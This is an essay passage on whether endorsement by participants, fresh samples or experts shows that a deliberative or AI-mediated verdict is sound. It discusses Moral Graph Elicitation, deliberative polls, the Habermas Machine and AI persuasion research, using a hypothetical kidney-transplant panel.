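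In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who used to act on one value and now act on another. In one, a parent who used to try to inspire discipline in a child comes to think that sparking the child's curiosity serves the same purpose better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

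To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value's score $r(v)$ depends on the scores of the values that point to it:

$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{L(u)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of values, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose 30 people agree that A is wiser than B, and 12 agree that D is wiser than A. Counting votes puts A first. Under PageRank the scores of B, A and D are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, so D wins, because its score includes 85% of A's. This lets a value that few people have thought of rise to the top, but it also gives a lot of influence to the few people who happened to read the story about A and D.

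This method rests on an argument that Klingefjord and colleagues take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Even without a universal standard, people can see that a particular change in values was a gain if the new value corrects an omission in the old one or clarifies what mattered about it. The person who changed can explain what they had been missing. But people can give such explanations for changes in opposite directions. Someone who converts to a faith and someone who leaves it can both describe the change as growth.

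### What 89% endorsed

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and surveyed them as soon as they finished. They report that 89.1% felt well represented. They also showed each participant their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that the position of their value was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

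For comparison, the researchers ran two Pol.is exercises modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's original request for help in picking rules. The other asked about the abortion request and started with 25 replies from the researchers' own interviews. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant question, including whether people trusted the process.

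These are good results for a 15-minute exercise on abortion, but they are weak evidence that the graph improves on raw opinion. GPT-4 had just interviewed each participant about what mattered to them and rewritten the card until they approved it, so they were likely to say that it expressed what they cared about. The Pol.is participants had no such interview, so the comparison shows that people feel better represented after a personal interview than after voting on strangers' statements, which would probably be true without the graph.

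Approval of a card can also hide an objection. One participant began by writing that abortion is murder, and GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence". She said that the card was right only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 tried twice more to reassure her, but she still approved the card "only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 then thanked her for submitting her value.

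Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants found their value's position fair, but this is weaker evidence of endorsement than their descriptions suggest. In the abstract, they say these participants thought the final graph was fair, though each participant saw only two neighbours of their own value, not the whole graph. In an appendix, they say these participants endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But someone can accept that their value deserves to rank below another without agreeing that the other is right, much as a losing candidate can accept an election result.

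The "wiser than" votes raise a more serious problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. GPT-4 first wrote what both values were "really about", then what the character had come to understand. A reader who votes no has to reject the character's own account of having grown. In an earlier report on the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team counted 71 possible arrows with enough votes to judge, and dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. This low level of dissent is hard to interpret, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction for every pair. If readers approved both, their votes would reflect how persuasive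 the stories were, not which value was wiser.

One result was closer to an independent test. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As the researchers added votes from more people, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. The voters were not told whose value it was, and the algorithm did not use that information, so the process could have failed. But this is one value on one question, and about four in five of the women with relevant experience had expressed other values. Someone who thinks abortion is murder would also deny that having considered one makes a person an expert on how to advise others.

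The participants rated the process without having used any chatbot trained on its results. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure approval among people who do not get their way. They recruited 181 participants online to vote on proposals such as a large rise in the minimum wage, and all of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some were randomly assigned to explore a display of other people's positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. Those who explored the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and the people who disagreed with them as more rational, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with those people.

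Fulay and colleagues' experiment is encouraging for legitimacy, since hearing why others disagree helps give the losing side a reason to accept a decision. For the other two aims, it is a warning that approval can rise without any gain in quality, because the display changed how people felt about the decisions but did not improve the decisions themselves.

### Agreeing with the group

People in a group may also go along with a conclusion without believing it. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, asked groups of four or five people to judge moral dilemmas in which a character breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people. Members judged each case privately, then jointly after discussion, then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian (more accepting of breaking the rule) than the private ones before or after. According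 to the paper's highlights (reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2021), individuals consented to a group judgment that they did not necessarily "buy into personally".

If Keshmirian and colleagues had asked participants for their endorsement at the end of the discussion, they would have recorded agreement that disappeared minutes later. They also found that groups were less stressed than individuals after answering. Distress may have been clouding the members' judgment until the group relieved it. Or distress may be how people sense that breaking the rule is wrong, and being in a group made it easier to ignore.

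Group discussion doesn't always push people's moral judgments in the same direction. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of 119 people in what its title calls an interdependent culture, the share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% when people answered on intuition to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* likewise found that adults were less likely to choose the utilitarian option in a group than alone. Dilemmas and populations differ between studies, so opposite results don't strictly contradict one another. But anyone who cites one group's shift as evidence that groups see moral questions more clearly would have to explain why other groups moved in the opposite direction.

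Larger deliberations with different rules show much less group pressure. Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, none of which asked participants for a joint decision. They measured *homogenization* by the fall in the standard deviation of a group's answers on the 0-to-1 scale, $H = s_1 - s_2$. They measured *polarization* by the movement of the group's mean towards the nearer extreme, and *domination* by its movement towards the initial views of the group's socially advantaged members. A group that only wanted to get along should score well above zero on all three.

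Luskin and colleagues' groups did not consistently converge, become more extreme or move towards the views of their advantaged members. Views became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average fall in standard deviation was only 0.013. Two members of a group of 20 could produce that by each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, less often than chance would suggest, and towards their advantaged members in 45% to 48%. Participants still changed their minds, with the average participant's answer moving by a fifth of the scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further.

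One limit of the study is that Fishkin, who co-wrote it, invented the deliberative poll. Another is that its three measures miss some kinds of influence. If a slanted briefing moves everybody by the same amount, the standard deviation does not change. Even so, the rules of deliberative polls probably explain much of the contrast with Keshmirian and colleagues' groups. The polls use anonymous questionnaires, discourage shows of hands, and do not press for consensus. If the kidney panel's 45 endorsements came from a show of hands on the last afternoon, they are much weaker evidence than 45 ticks on an anonymous form.

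### Defending views one never held

Even when anonymity protects people from one another, they still readily justify whatever they find themselves believing. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, such as "governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime". When a participant turned the page, two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing replacements with the opposite meaning beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to agree with permitting it. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

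Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued fluently for it. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. In a later experiment on political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that false feedback about people's earlier answers could shift their views, and that some of the shift remained a week later.

The result matters most for the third kind of endorsement, a member's claim to have changed their mind for good reasons. If people can sincerely argue for a position they never chose, a clear explanation is poor evidence that the stated reasons caused the change. The result also casts doubt on members' recollections of their earlier views, which researchers collected at the end of most of the Citizens' Initiative Reviews.

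After two days of argument, most of the panel's members would surely notice if somebody else reversed their recorded vote, which puts them in a better position than people stopped for a short survey. A subtler risk is that a member who drifted from yes to no during a friendly lunch later credits the change to the doctor's evidence. Organisers can reduce this risk by having members write down their answer and main reason before the briefing, then returning the page at the end.

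### How long a changed mind lasts

If two days of thought bring people closer to their own considered opinion, they might be expected to stay there. A large test of this began in Dallas in September 2019, when 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend discussing immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy. The researchers also surveyed 844 people who did not attend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined answers to the 26 most polarised questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and measured it again ten months later. The averages for the participants were:

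| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | just under 30% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | about 15% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | about 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | over 90% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |

Ten months later, most of the large changes in opinion had disappeared. The change on health care lasted but was small to begin with. The remaining overall change appeared to vanish when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with the control group's. Yet participants' median rating of the weekend on the evaluation questions was close to 10 out of 10, and the ratings varied too little for the researchers to use in their analysis. Near-total approval at the end of the weekend did not mean that the changes in opinion would last.

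A year later, in October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with about 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a general awakening, in which participants followed the campaign more closely, were more confident that their views were worth hearing, and learned more about politics in the following months. But participants were also better educated than the control group and started a third of a point further to the left. A statistical model that allowed for party, education, policy views and opinions of the candidates predicted most participants' choices well, though it underestimated support for Biden among those with moderately liberal or centrist views. The difference between the groups therefore probably came partly from the weekend and partly from who attended it.

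Fishkin and colleagues say that participants' return to their earlier opinions does not undermine deliberative polling as a way of consulting the public. The poll, they say, shows what people think when the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This is a reasonable defence, because forgetting an argument does not refute it, just as failing a chemistry exam ten months after the course does not show that a student never understood the chemistry.

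But the defence works only if the opinion on Sunday evening was the better one and later influences spoiled it. The July opinion was formed after ten months of living with the issues, including the start of a pandemic, so a sceptic could say that it was the considered one and that the weekend had distorted people's views. Neither the ratings nor the follow-up survey can show which opinion has more authority.

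### Why trust the person who has reflected?

The same question arises for theories of well-being that define what is good for someone as what they would want if fully informed. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that a person has reason to defer to such an ideal version of herself. Enough new knowledge and experience can change her character as well as her beliefs, and she may end up with concerns she would now find alien. A panellist who spends two days with transplant patients may come to care more about them than about patients she never met. She is better informed, but someone at the back of the transplant queue who has never drunk alcohol can ask why her new sympathies should count.

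David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that there may be no single vantage point from which to compare all the options. Someone who has tried many ways of life cannot know what one of them is like for a person who has known no other. An ideal self might also see an ordinary life the way a healthy person sees life after severe brain damage, and decide it is not worth living.

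Peter Railton suggested a reply to this last worry in 1986. He treated the ideal self as an adviser that considers what it would want for the actual person, limits included, rather than for itself. Applied to the panel, this means asking members what they would recommend to someone who knew only what they knew on Friday, and what arguments they would use to persuade that person. Other people can check those arguments, which they cannot do with a member's feeling of having grown.

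David Enoch raised a different difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People who want to know the time look for a working clock in good light because there is a correct time and good conditions help them read it. If there is an independent moral truth, we can trust reflective people for the same reason. But some theorists hold that a moral view is correct only because people would hold it under ideal conditions. They cannot say that those conditions help people see an independent truth, so they need another explanation of why these conditions matter and not others. Sobel replied in 2009 that they can explain this because people care about things as they really are, so correcting people's mistaken beliefs respects the concern they already had. The reply works well for members who changed their vote after learning how long former drinkers live with a new kidney. It works less well for members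 who learned no new facts but came away with different feelings about responsibility.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may give different results. For example, the health service might run two equally fair weekend panels. One begins with patients' stories and ends with survival statistics, and the other reverses the order. The first panel votes to ignore past drinking, the second votes to count it, and 45 of the 50 members of each panel endorse their own result. The level of endorsement cannot show which verdict is better, because it is the same for both. Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. He thinks people can consult their possible future selves as they would consult knowledgeable friends, but must choose which of them to listen to.

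### Making endorsement harder to win

Rosati suggested part of a remedy in 1996. She proposed that what someone would want under certain conditions has authority over her only if she, as she is now, has reason to care about what she would want under those conditions. Organisers can apply this by seeking members' consent to the method before the weekend. They give members the programme, the list of speakers and the rules for discussion, and ask whether they would trust a verdict reached in this way, even one they disagreed with. Members respond before the weekend can influence them, so their consent answers the complaint that the process first changed people and then asked the changed people for permission. It doesn't show that the verdict will be good, because people may misjudge what the weekend will be like.

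The other safeguards follow from the studies. Members should answer anonymously, and again some months later, when their warmth towards the group has faded. A comparison group should answer the kidney question on the same dates. The later questionnaire should have separate questions about the verdict and the process, and should include each member's original written answer so that they don't have to rely on memory. Organisers should also report approval among those who lost separately, because people who got the verdict they wanted are likely to approve of the process, so their approval is weak evidence of its legitimacy.

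The organisers of the kidney panel have done none of this yet, so the 45 endorsements are little evidence that the verdict is closer to the truth, or to what the public would think after full consideration. Events of this kind normally get ratings near the top of the scale, whatever happened to people's opinions. The endorsements do make it unlikely that many members felt cheated or silenced.

The 45 endorsements are stronger evidence of legitimacy, because at least 17 of the 22 members who wanted past drinking to count accept a decision that went against them. If most of those 17 still accept it on an anonymous form three months later, the health service has good evidence that participants can accept a decision they opposed. The five who refused are also worth interviewing. It would be unsurprising if they disliked the outcome, but if all five say that staff cut short any discussion of personal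 responsibility, the organisers will learn more about the panel from that complaint than from the other 45 answers.

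## Endorsement by people who did not deliberate

The 45 endorsements came from people the weekend had already influenced. To avoid this problem, researchers draw a *fresh sample*, a new random group of non-participants from the same population, and ask its members to judge the output. They never read the briefing, so any slant in it can't have changed their minds. The test avoids circularity by influence, at least until someone shows them the panel's arguments.

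What their approval means depends on what they see. The health service has four options:

| What fresh people see | In the kidney case | What their approval mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | "Past heavy drinking should not lower a patient's priority" | How close the verdict is to raw opinion |
| The verdict with its reasons | The same sentence and a page of the panel's arguments | Whether those arguments move people who have heard nothing else |
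| Refined and raw outputs side by side, without labels | The panel's statement next to a statement of the poll majority's view | Which output people prefer when they can't defer to its source |
| A description of the process only | Fifty people picked by lot, two days, doctors and patients as witnesses | Trust in this way of deciding, whatever the verdict |

Asking people only whether they agree with the verdict is close to running the poll again. Asking them to compare the panel's statement with the poll's, without labels, is a stricter test because nobody can approve of a statement out of respect for the panel. It is awkward to arrange, though, because someone has to turn the poll's percentage into a statement as well written as the panel's. Researchers who describe only the process should do so before people hear the verdict, because the verdict would influence their answers.

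### How organisers can explain away either answer

Critics and defenders of a panel can each explain away the opinions of people who did not take part. If those people already agree with the panel's verdict, a critic can say that a poll would have reached it more cheaply and that the weekend of deliberation may have changed nothing. If they disagree, the organisers can reply that these people haven't considered the matter, which is why the health service held a panel in the first place.

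When people see only the verdict, the test favours panels that keep their initial opinion. A panel that began with 62% in favour of lowering drinkers' priority and stayed there could expect about 62% of people who had not deliberated to approve. A panel that changed its mind could expect about 38%, even if its reasons were excellent. Where raw opinion is mistaken, a process can improve on it only by moving away from it, which lowers approval.

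In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants ranked chatbot responses without having read the Model Spec, a document the company had refined. Their raw preferences matched verdicts drawn from the document 80% of the time. That is fairly high, because OpenAI wrote the prompts around principles in the February 2025 version that people could plausibly regard as subjective. Agreement was strong on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and weaker on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

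However, OpenAI points out that the model applying the Spec had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. It might have agreed with the crowd quite often without the Spec. Having it rank the same responses without the Spec would have shown how much of the 80% agreement came from the document.

OpenAI treated the disagreements as possible reasons to change the Spec, whereas Fishkin treats a gap between raw and refined opinion as a sign that the public needs a chance to think. Either response can be right, depending on whether the drafters or the public understood the issue better, and one cannot tell which from a rate of agreement.

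### Lafont and Fishkin on deferring to a panel

Lafont's objection to giving panels power concerns outsiders who disagree with the panel. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines *politically blind deference* as following someone's decision with no reason to expect that you would have decided the same way after thinking about it with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin. Ignorance alone doesn't make deference blind, because a person who knows nothing about a technical question may still have reason to think that the decision-maker shares her aims. Deference to experts can also be blind, since she may be sure that a panel is wiser than she is and have no idea whether it would decide as she would. Lafont thinks that people who must accept the majority verdict of a random sample are deferring blindly.

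Lafont argues that endorsement by people who did not deliberate matters even if the panel really is wiser, because political decisions coerce people who have an equal right to make the law. Scientists may ignore long-disproven views to get to the truth faster, but citizens owe an answer even to fellow citizens whom they think entirely wrong. A mother who forbids her son to text while driving may be certain that she is right, but she still owes him reasons that address his concerns, so that he can come to accept the rule as his own. Having to answer him also means that she might lose the argument. If she forbade a vegan diet instead, he might eventually persuade her.

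Fishkin replies that the panel is supposed to differ from the public. Most people have little reason to study a policy when their vote is one in millions, so an ordinary poll largely records impressions from headlines. Most people take part in neither the poll nor the panel, and a government that wants to follow the public has to choose between the poll's majority and the panel's. If a jury voted both before and after a trial, we would want the second vote to decide the case.

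Fishkin's main example is a Japanese deliberative poll on whether to replace part of the state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29% once participants considered the risk that each person would bear. Fishkin argues that people who did not take part need not follow such a result blindly, because they can see the reason for the change.

Some arithmetic lets us apply Lafont's definition to both cases. She accepts that a citizen does not defer blindly if she follows majority rule because a theorem shows that it gives her what she wants most often, so statistical grounds for expecting agreement seem to count. Suppose that the kidney panel's shift came from nine members who moved from yes to no. Then only 29% of the 31 who started at yes ended up supporting the verdict. An outsider who now says yes should expect that she would probably still say yes after the same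 weekend, so she has evidence that she would not have reached the panel's verdict. With 31 people the figure is rough, but even the top of its margin of error, about 45%, is below half.

In Japan, at least 58% of the plan's initial supporters (40 of every 69) must have abandoned it. A typical supporter outside the event therefore had reason to think she would have done the same, which makes Fishkin's reply much stronger for Japanese pensions than for the kidney panel. Organisers who want outsiders to defer should publish how many people changed sides from each starting position, because the totals alone don't show how people who started with an outsider's view ended up.

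To shrink the gap between people who have deliberated and people who have not, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to attend local discussions. If nearly everyone attended, hardly anyone would have to defer to those who had deliberated, but researchers would also have almost no one left to ask who had not.

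The political scientists Bächtiger and Goldberg take a middle position, which they call semi-blind deference. They note that even after well-known assemblies in Ireland and British Columbia, many outsiders had heard little more than that the assembly took place and how it voted. They think such people can reasonably use a panel's recommendation as a shortcut, though how much they should check it depends on the case. Someone whose half-formed opinion matches the recommendation can accept it without further work. Someone whose opinion conflicts with a large majority of the panel, say 70%, should look at its arguments and at other sources. A 52 to 48 split is mostly a sign that people should consider the question themselves. Bächtiger and Goldberg don't expect a recommendation to help people who already hold strong views.

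The kidney panel voted 28 to 22, a 56% majority that is closer to an even split than to a consensus. On Bächtiger and Goldberg's account, outsiders should therefore read the panel's arguments before deferring to it. The most relevant figure is then approval among people who read the verdict with its reasons, as the account recommends.

### Accepting a decision without agreeing with it

A health service might care more about whether people would accept the panel's decision than whether they agree with it. Survey experiments can help to distinguish acceptance from agreement. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of hypothetical cases at random and see which ones change people's ratings. Goldberg used one to study how legitimate minipublics seem to people outside them. Respondents preferred recommendations backed by a clear majority of more than 60% to those backed by 52%,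 but a 90% majority did not increase their support further. People who generally favoured citizen participation wanted panels to advise rather than decide.

These findings are useful to organisers, who now know that a 28 to 22 vote may look unconvincing whatever the verdict. But people can easily approve of a hypothetical panel that hasn't taken anything from them. A stricter experiment would also vary the outcome. Researchers would record each person's view on past drinking, then tell some that the panel had voted to count it and others that it had voted to ignore it. They would tell other groups that officials had made the same decisions without a panel.

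Suppose people who get the verdict they wanted rate the panel's decision 70 out of 100 for legitimacy, and people who don't rate it 40. The 30-point gap shows how much the ratings depend on the verdict. If those who lose rate the same decision by officials at 25, the panel has added 15 points among the people hardest to convince. (The figures are invented.)

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to write a group's refined judgment. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They tested it with more than 5,700 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

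Each member of a group spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

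The participants then rank several of the resulting statements. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account. The participants rank these too, then choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators'. Length affected ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it.

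Participants in three other sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a statement more after working on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that did not receive them. Participants preferred the statements written using the criticisms.

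Tessler and colleagues also recruited 155 judges who had not taken part in the discussions to rate the human and machine statements. The judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarising.

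The paper's one-page summary nevertheless claims higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The closest support in the judges' ratings is the result about the writer's own opinion, but a statement free of its writer's opinion can still be an unfair summary of everyone else's.

The researchers' analysis of the texts gives better evidence about fairness. They placed each opinion and group statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question, and estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. People in the minority thus gained influence over the wording, but majorities still grew slightly more often than minorities did.

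These results show that the machine summarizes a group's opinions well, but not that its summaries improve those opinions. The outside judges compared two refined statements with each other, so they did not judge either against the raw opinion that the process is supposed to improve on. Participants made a similar comparison to the missing one, and in two-thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. But they had just spent the round helping to shape that statement, so their preference has the same weakness as the kidney panel's endorsements.

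The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such events, recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, the participants used the machine to discuss nine issues. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making entry easier for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not move.

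Tessler and colleagues tested whether a slant in the machine's statements explained these changes. They found no significant link, though the estimated effect was in that direction. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies include, so participants learned little except what others in their group thought.

The researchers trained the machine to write statements that group members would endorse, so high endorsement mostly shows that the training worked. A vague statement such as "Public services matter, and the government should spend money wisely" might win nearly everyone's approval while settling nothing. The outside judges' ratings for informativeness suggest that the machine didn't resort to such statements in small groups. Tessler and colleagues also argue that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of where they agree and differ, without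 sharing every view in it. This is a good reason to value the machine as a mediator, but it makes endorsement even weaker evidence that a moral judgment is sound.

Several of the same researchers reassessed the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026). They say the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the information behind people's opinions and concentrated on combining those opinions fairly. They worry that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. Nobody could easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that no one had expressed, and participants might learn to misstate their views to steer the result. The system's predictions could also be less accurate for people who write non-standard English.

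One proposed remedy for the problem of scale is to seek agreement in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at each stage, which would help them see whether the system had represented them, but not whether they had been right.

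Tessler and colleagues open the same paper with the real case of kidney transplant allocation in the United States. In the early 2000s, patients and doctors objected to the allocation rules, and rounds of public consultation led to a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years. The praise is good evidence of legitimacy because it came from people who had to live with the rules. It is weaker evidence of endorsement by outsiders, because the consultation had invited everyone affected to take part.

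### What else can raise approval

Someone who did not deliberate, and hears only that a citizens' panel voted 28 to 22, learns what other people think without learning their arguments. The experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* shows that this can be enough to change a moral judgment. In it, 2,159 adults each judged two disputes from a Reddit forum where users say who is at fault, and rated their own confidence. Some then saw how Reddit users had split, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group sorted the dispute by topic. Everyone then judged the dispute again.

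A judgment counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group and 15.9% among people who saw how opinion was split. Among those who discovered they were in the minority, it happened in 27.3% of cases. Among people who saw only how certain each side sounded, judgments weakened in 18.5% of cases when the other side sounded more certain and in 5.3% when it didn't.

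In many of these changes, people only became less confident, so the effect on a yes-or-no question would be smaller. But Reddit users are a self-selected group, and a randomly chosen panel that has questioned doctors might well influence people more. Deferring to such a panel may be sensible, but approval given out of deference is a poor check on the panel, because the same person would have approved of the opposite verdict too.

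The health service could measure this effect without deceiving anyone, because the majority of the public and the majority of the panel disagreed. It could tell one group that 62% of the public favoured lowering drinkers' priority, tell another that the panel voted 28 to 22 against it, and give a third group no figures. If approval of the verdict differs greatly between the groups, much of that approval depends on which majority people heard about.

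Giving people reasons creates a different problem, because they may respond to the amount of argument they hear rather than its quality. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Champion debaters shifted people's views on UK policies by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted them by about 13. When the researchers made an AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

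Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. These correlations don't prove that claims cause the persuasion, and a 14-minute chat is different from a page that a reader can check at leisure. But if a language model drafted the kidney panel's reasons and packed them with facts, the number of claims might likewise lead fresh people to approve. Researchers should therefore match the length and number of claims in the statements they compare, and check the facts themselves.

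Persuasion of this kind also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The health service should therefore question both the panel's members and the people who did not deliberate again after some months.

### Reading 41% and 53%

Suppose a citizens' panel decides that past heavy drinking should not lower a patient's priority. The health service then recruits 1,000 people who were not on the panel, randomly splits them in half, and tells both halves the verdict. Among those told only the verdict, 41% approve of it, compared with 53% among those who also read a page of the panel's reasons.

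The 41% is about what we would expect from the original poll, in which at most 38% of respondents opposed lowering drinkers' priority. The three-point difference is within the margin of error of about five points, so there is no clear sign that people deferred to the panel. There is also no sign that the public had already reached the panel's conclusion on its own.

The reasons raised approval by 12 points, plus or minus about six, so the effect is probably real. Persuasion can explain the difference more easily than respect for panels can, because both halves knew that the verdict came from a panel. If nobody moved the other way, the page changed the minds of about one in five people who would otherwise have disapproved. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders changed the minds of between 24% and 34% of the people who began by opposing them, on policy positions that the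 debaters had picked as the easiest to argue for. A one-sided page could plausibly persuade nearly as large a share of opponents to accept a mediocre case.

The panel's support for the verdict rose by 18 points over two days, and reading a single page produced two-thirds of that rise among people who had not deliberated. The page may contain most of what the panel learned. Alternatively, the staff who wrote the panel's briefing may have helped write the page, and the same slant may have swayed both groups.

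To tell these apart, the health service needs a third group to read an equally long page by the 22 members who lost the vote. If this page cuts approval from 41% to about 29%, each side's arguments are equally persuasive, and the 12-point gain from the panel's page is no evidence for its verdict. If approval hardly moves, the majority's reasons have something the minority's lack. A fourth group should read both pages, in random order. Its answer would be the most informative, because these people would have the strongest arguments on each side, though without two days to discuss them.

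A 53% majority is thin, and its margin of error includes half. The 47% who read the reasons and still disapproved matter more for legitimacy. The health service should ask them why they disagree and whether they would accept the rule anyway. If most of them say that drinkers brought the illness on themselves, and the panel's page discusses that argument at length, they have either missed the panel's answer or found it unconvincing, and a short follow-up question would show which. But if many say that rules that seem unfair will make fewer people agree to donate their organs, and the panel never discussed donors, the organisers can't blame the disagreement on a lack of thought, because people who spent five minutes on the question have noticed something that the panel missed in two days.

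## Review by experts

Organisers often turn to experts because some questions are largely factual. For example, the panel and the people who raised the worry can't work out just by thinking harder whether fewer people would donate organs under rules they thought unfair. Researchers who study organ donation might be able to answer that. Like a fresh sample, experts took no part in the process, but they know more about some part of the question.

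The value of experts' approval depends on what they check and what they are expert in. A reviewer can check the facts the panel relied on, such as how long former heavy drinkers live with a new kidney. A reviewer can also check the reasoning from those facts to the verdict, or the verdict itself. The reviewers may be moral philosophers, subject specialists such as transplant doctors, or people with direct experience, such as dialysis patients and former drinkers. Only some combinations of reviewer and task rely on *moral expertise*, the ability to reach correct moral verdicts more reliably than most people do.

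| Reviewer | Facts | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophers | Outside their training | Can find gaps, hidden premises and unanswered objections | Needs moral expertise |
| Subject specialists | Can check them against records and research | Can find conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Needs moral expertise, which medical training doesn't supply |
| People with direct experience | Can correct the account of what the illness and treatment are like | Can point out interests the panel forgot | Needs moral expertise if the aim is truth, but not if it is legitimacy |

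If the briefing claims that former drinkers keep a new kidney as long as other patients do, a transplant doctor can check the claim against hospital records and may find it false. The same doctor might then reject the panel's verdict because they believe kidneys should go to the patients in whom they will last longest, but that is a moral premise, and medical expertise doesn't make it true.

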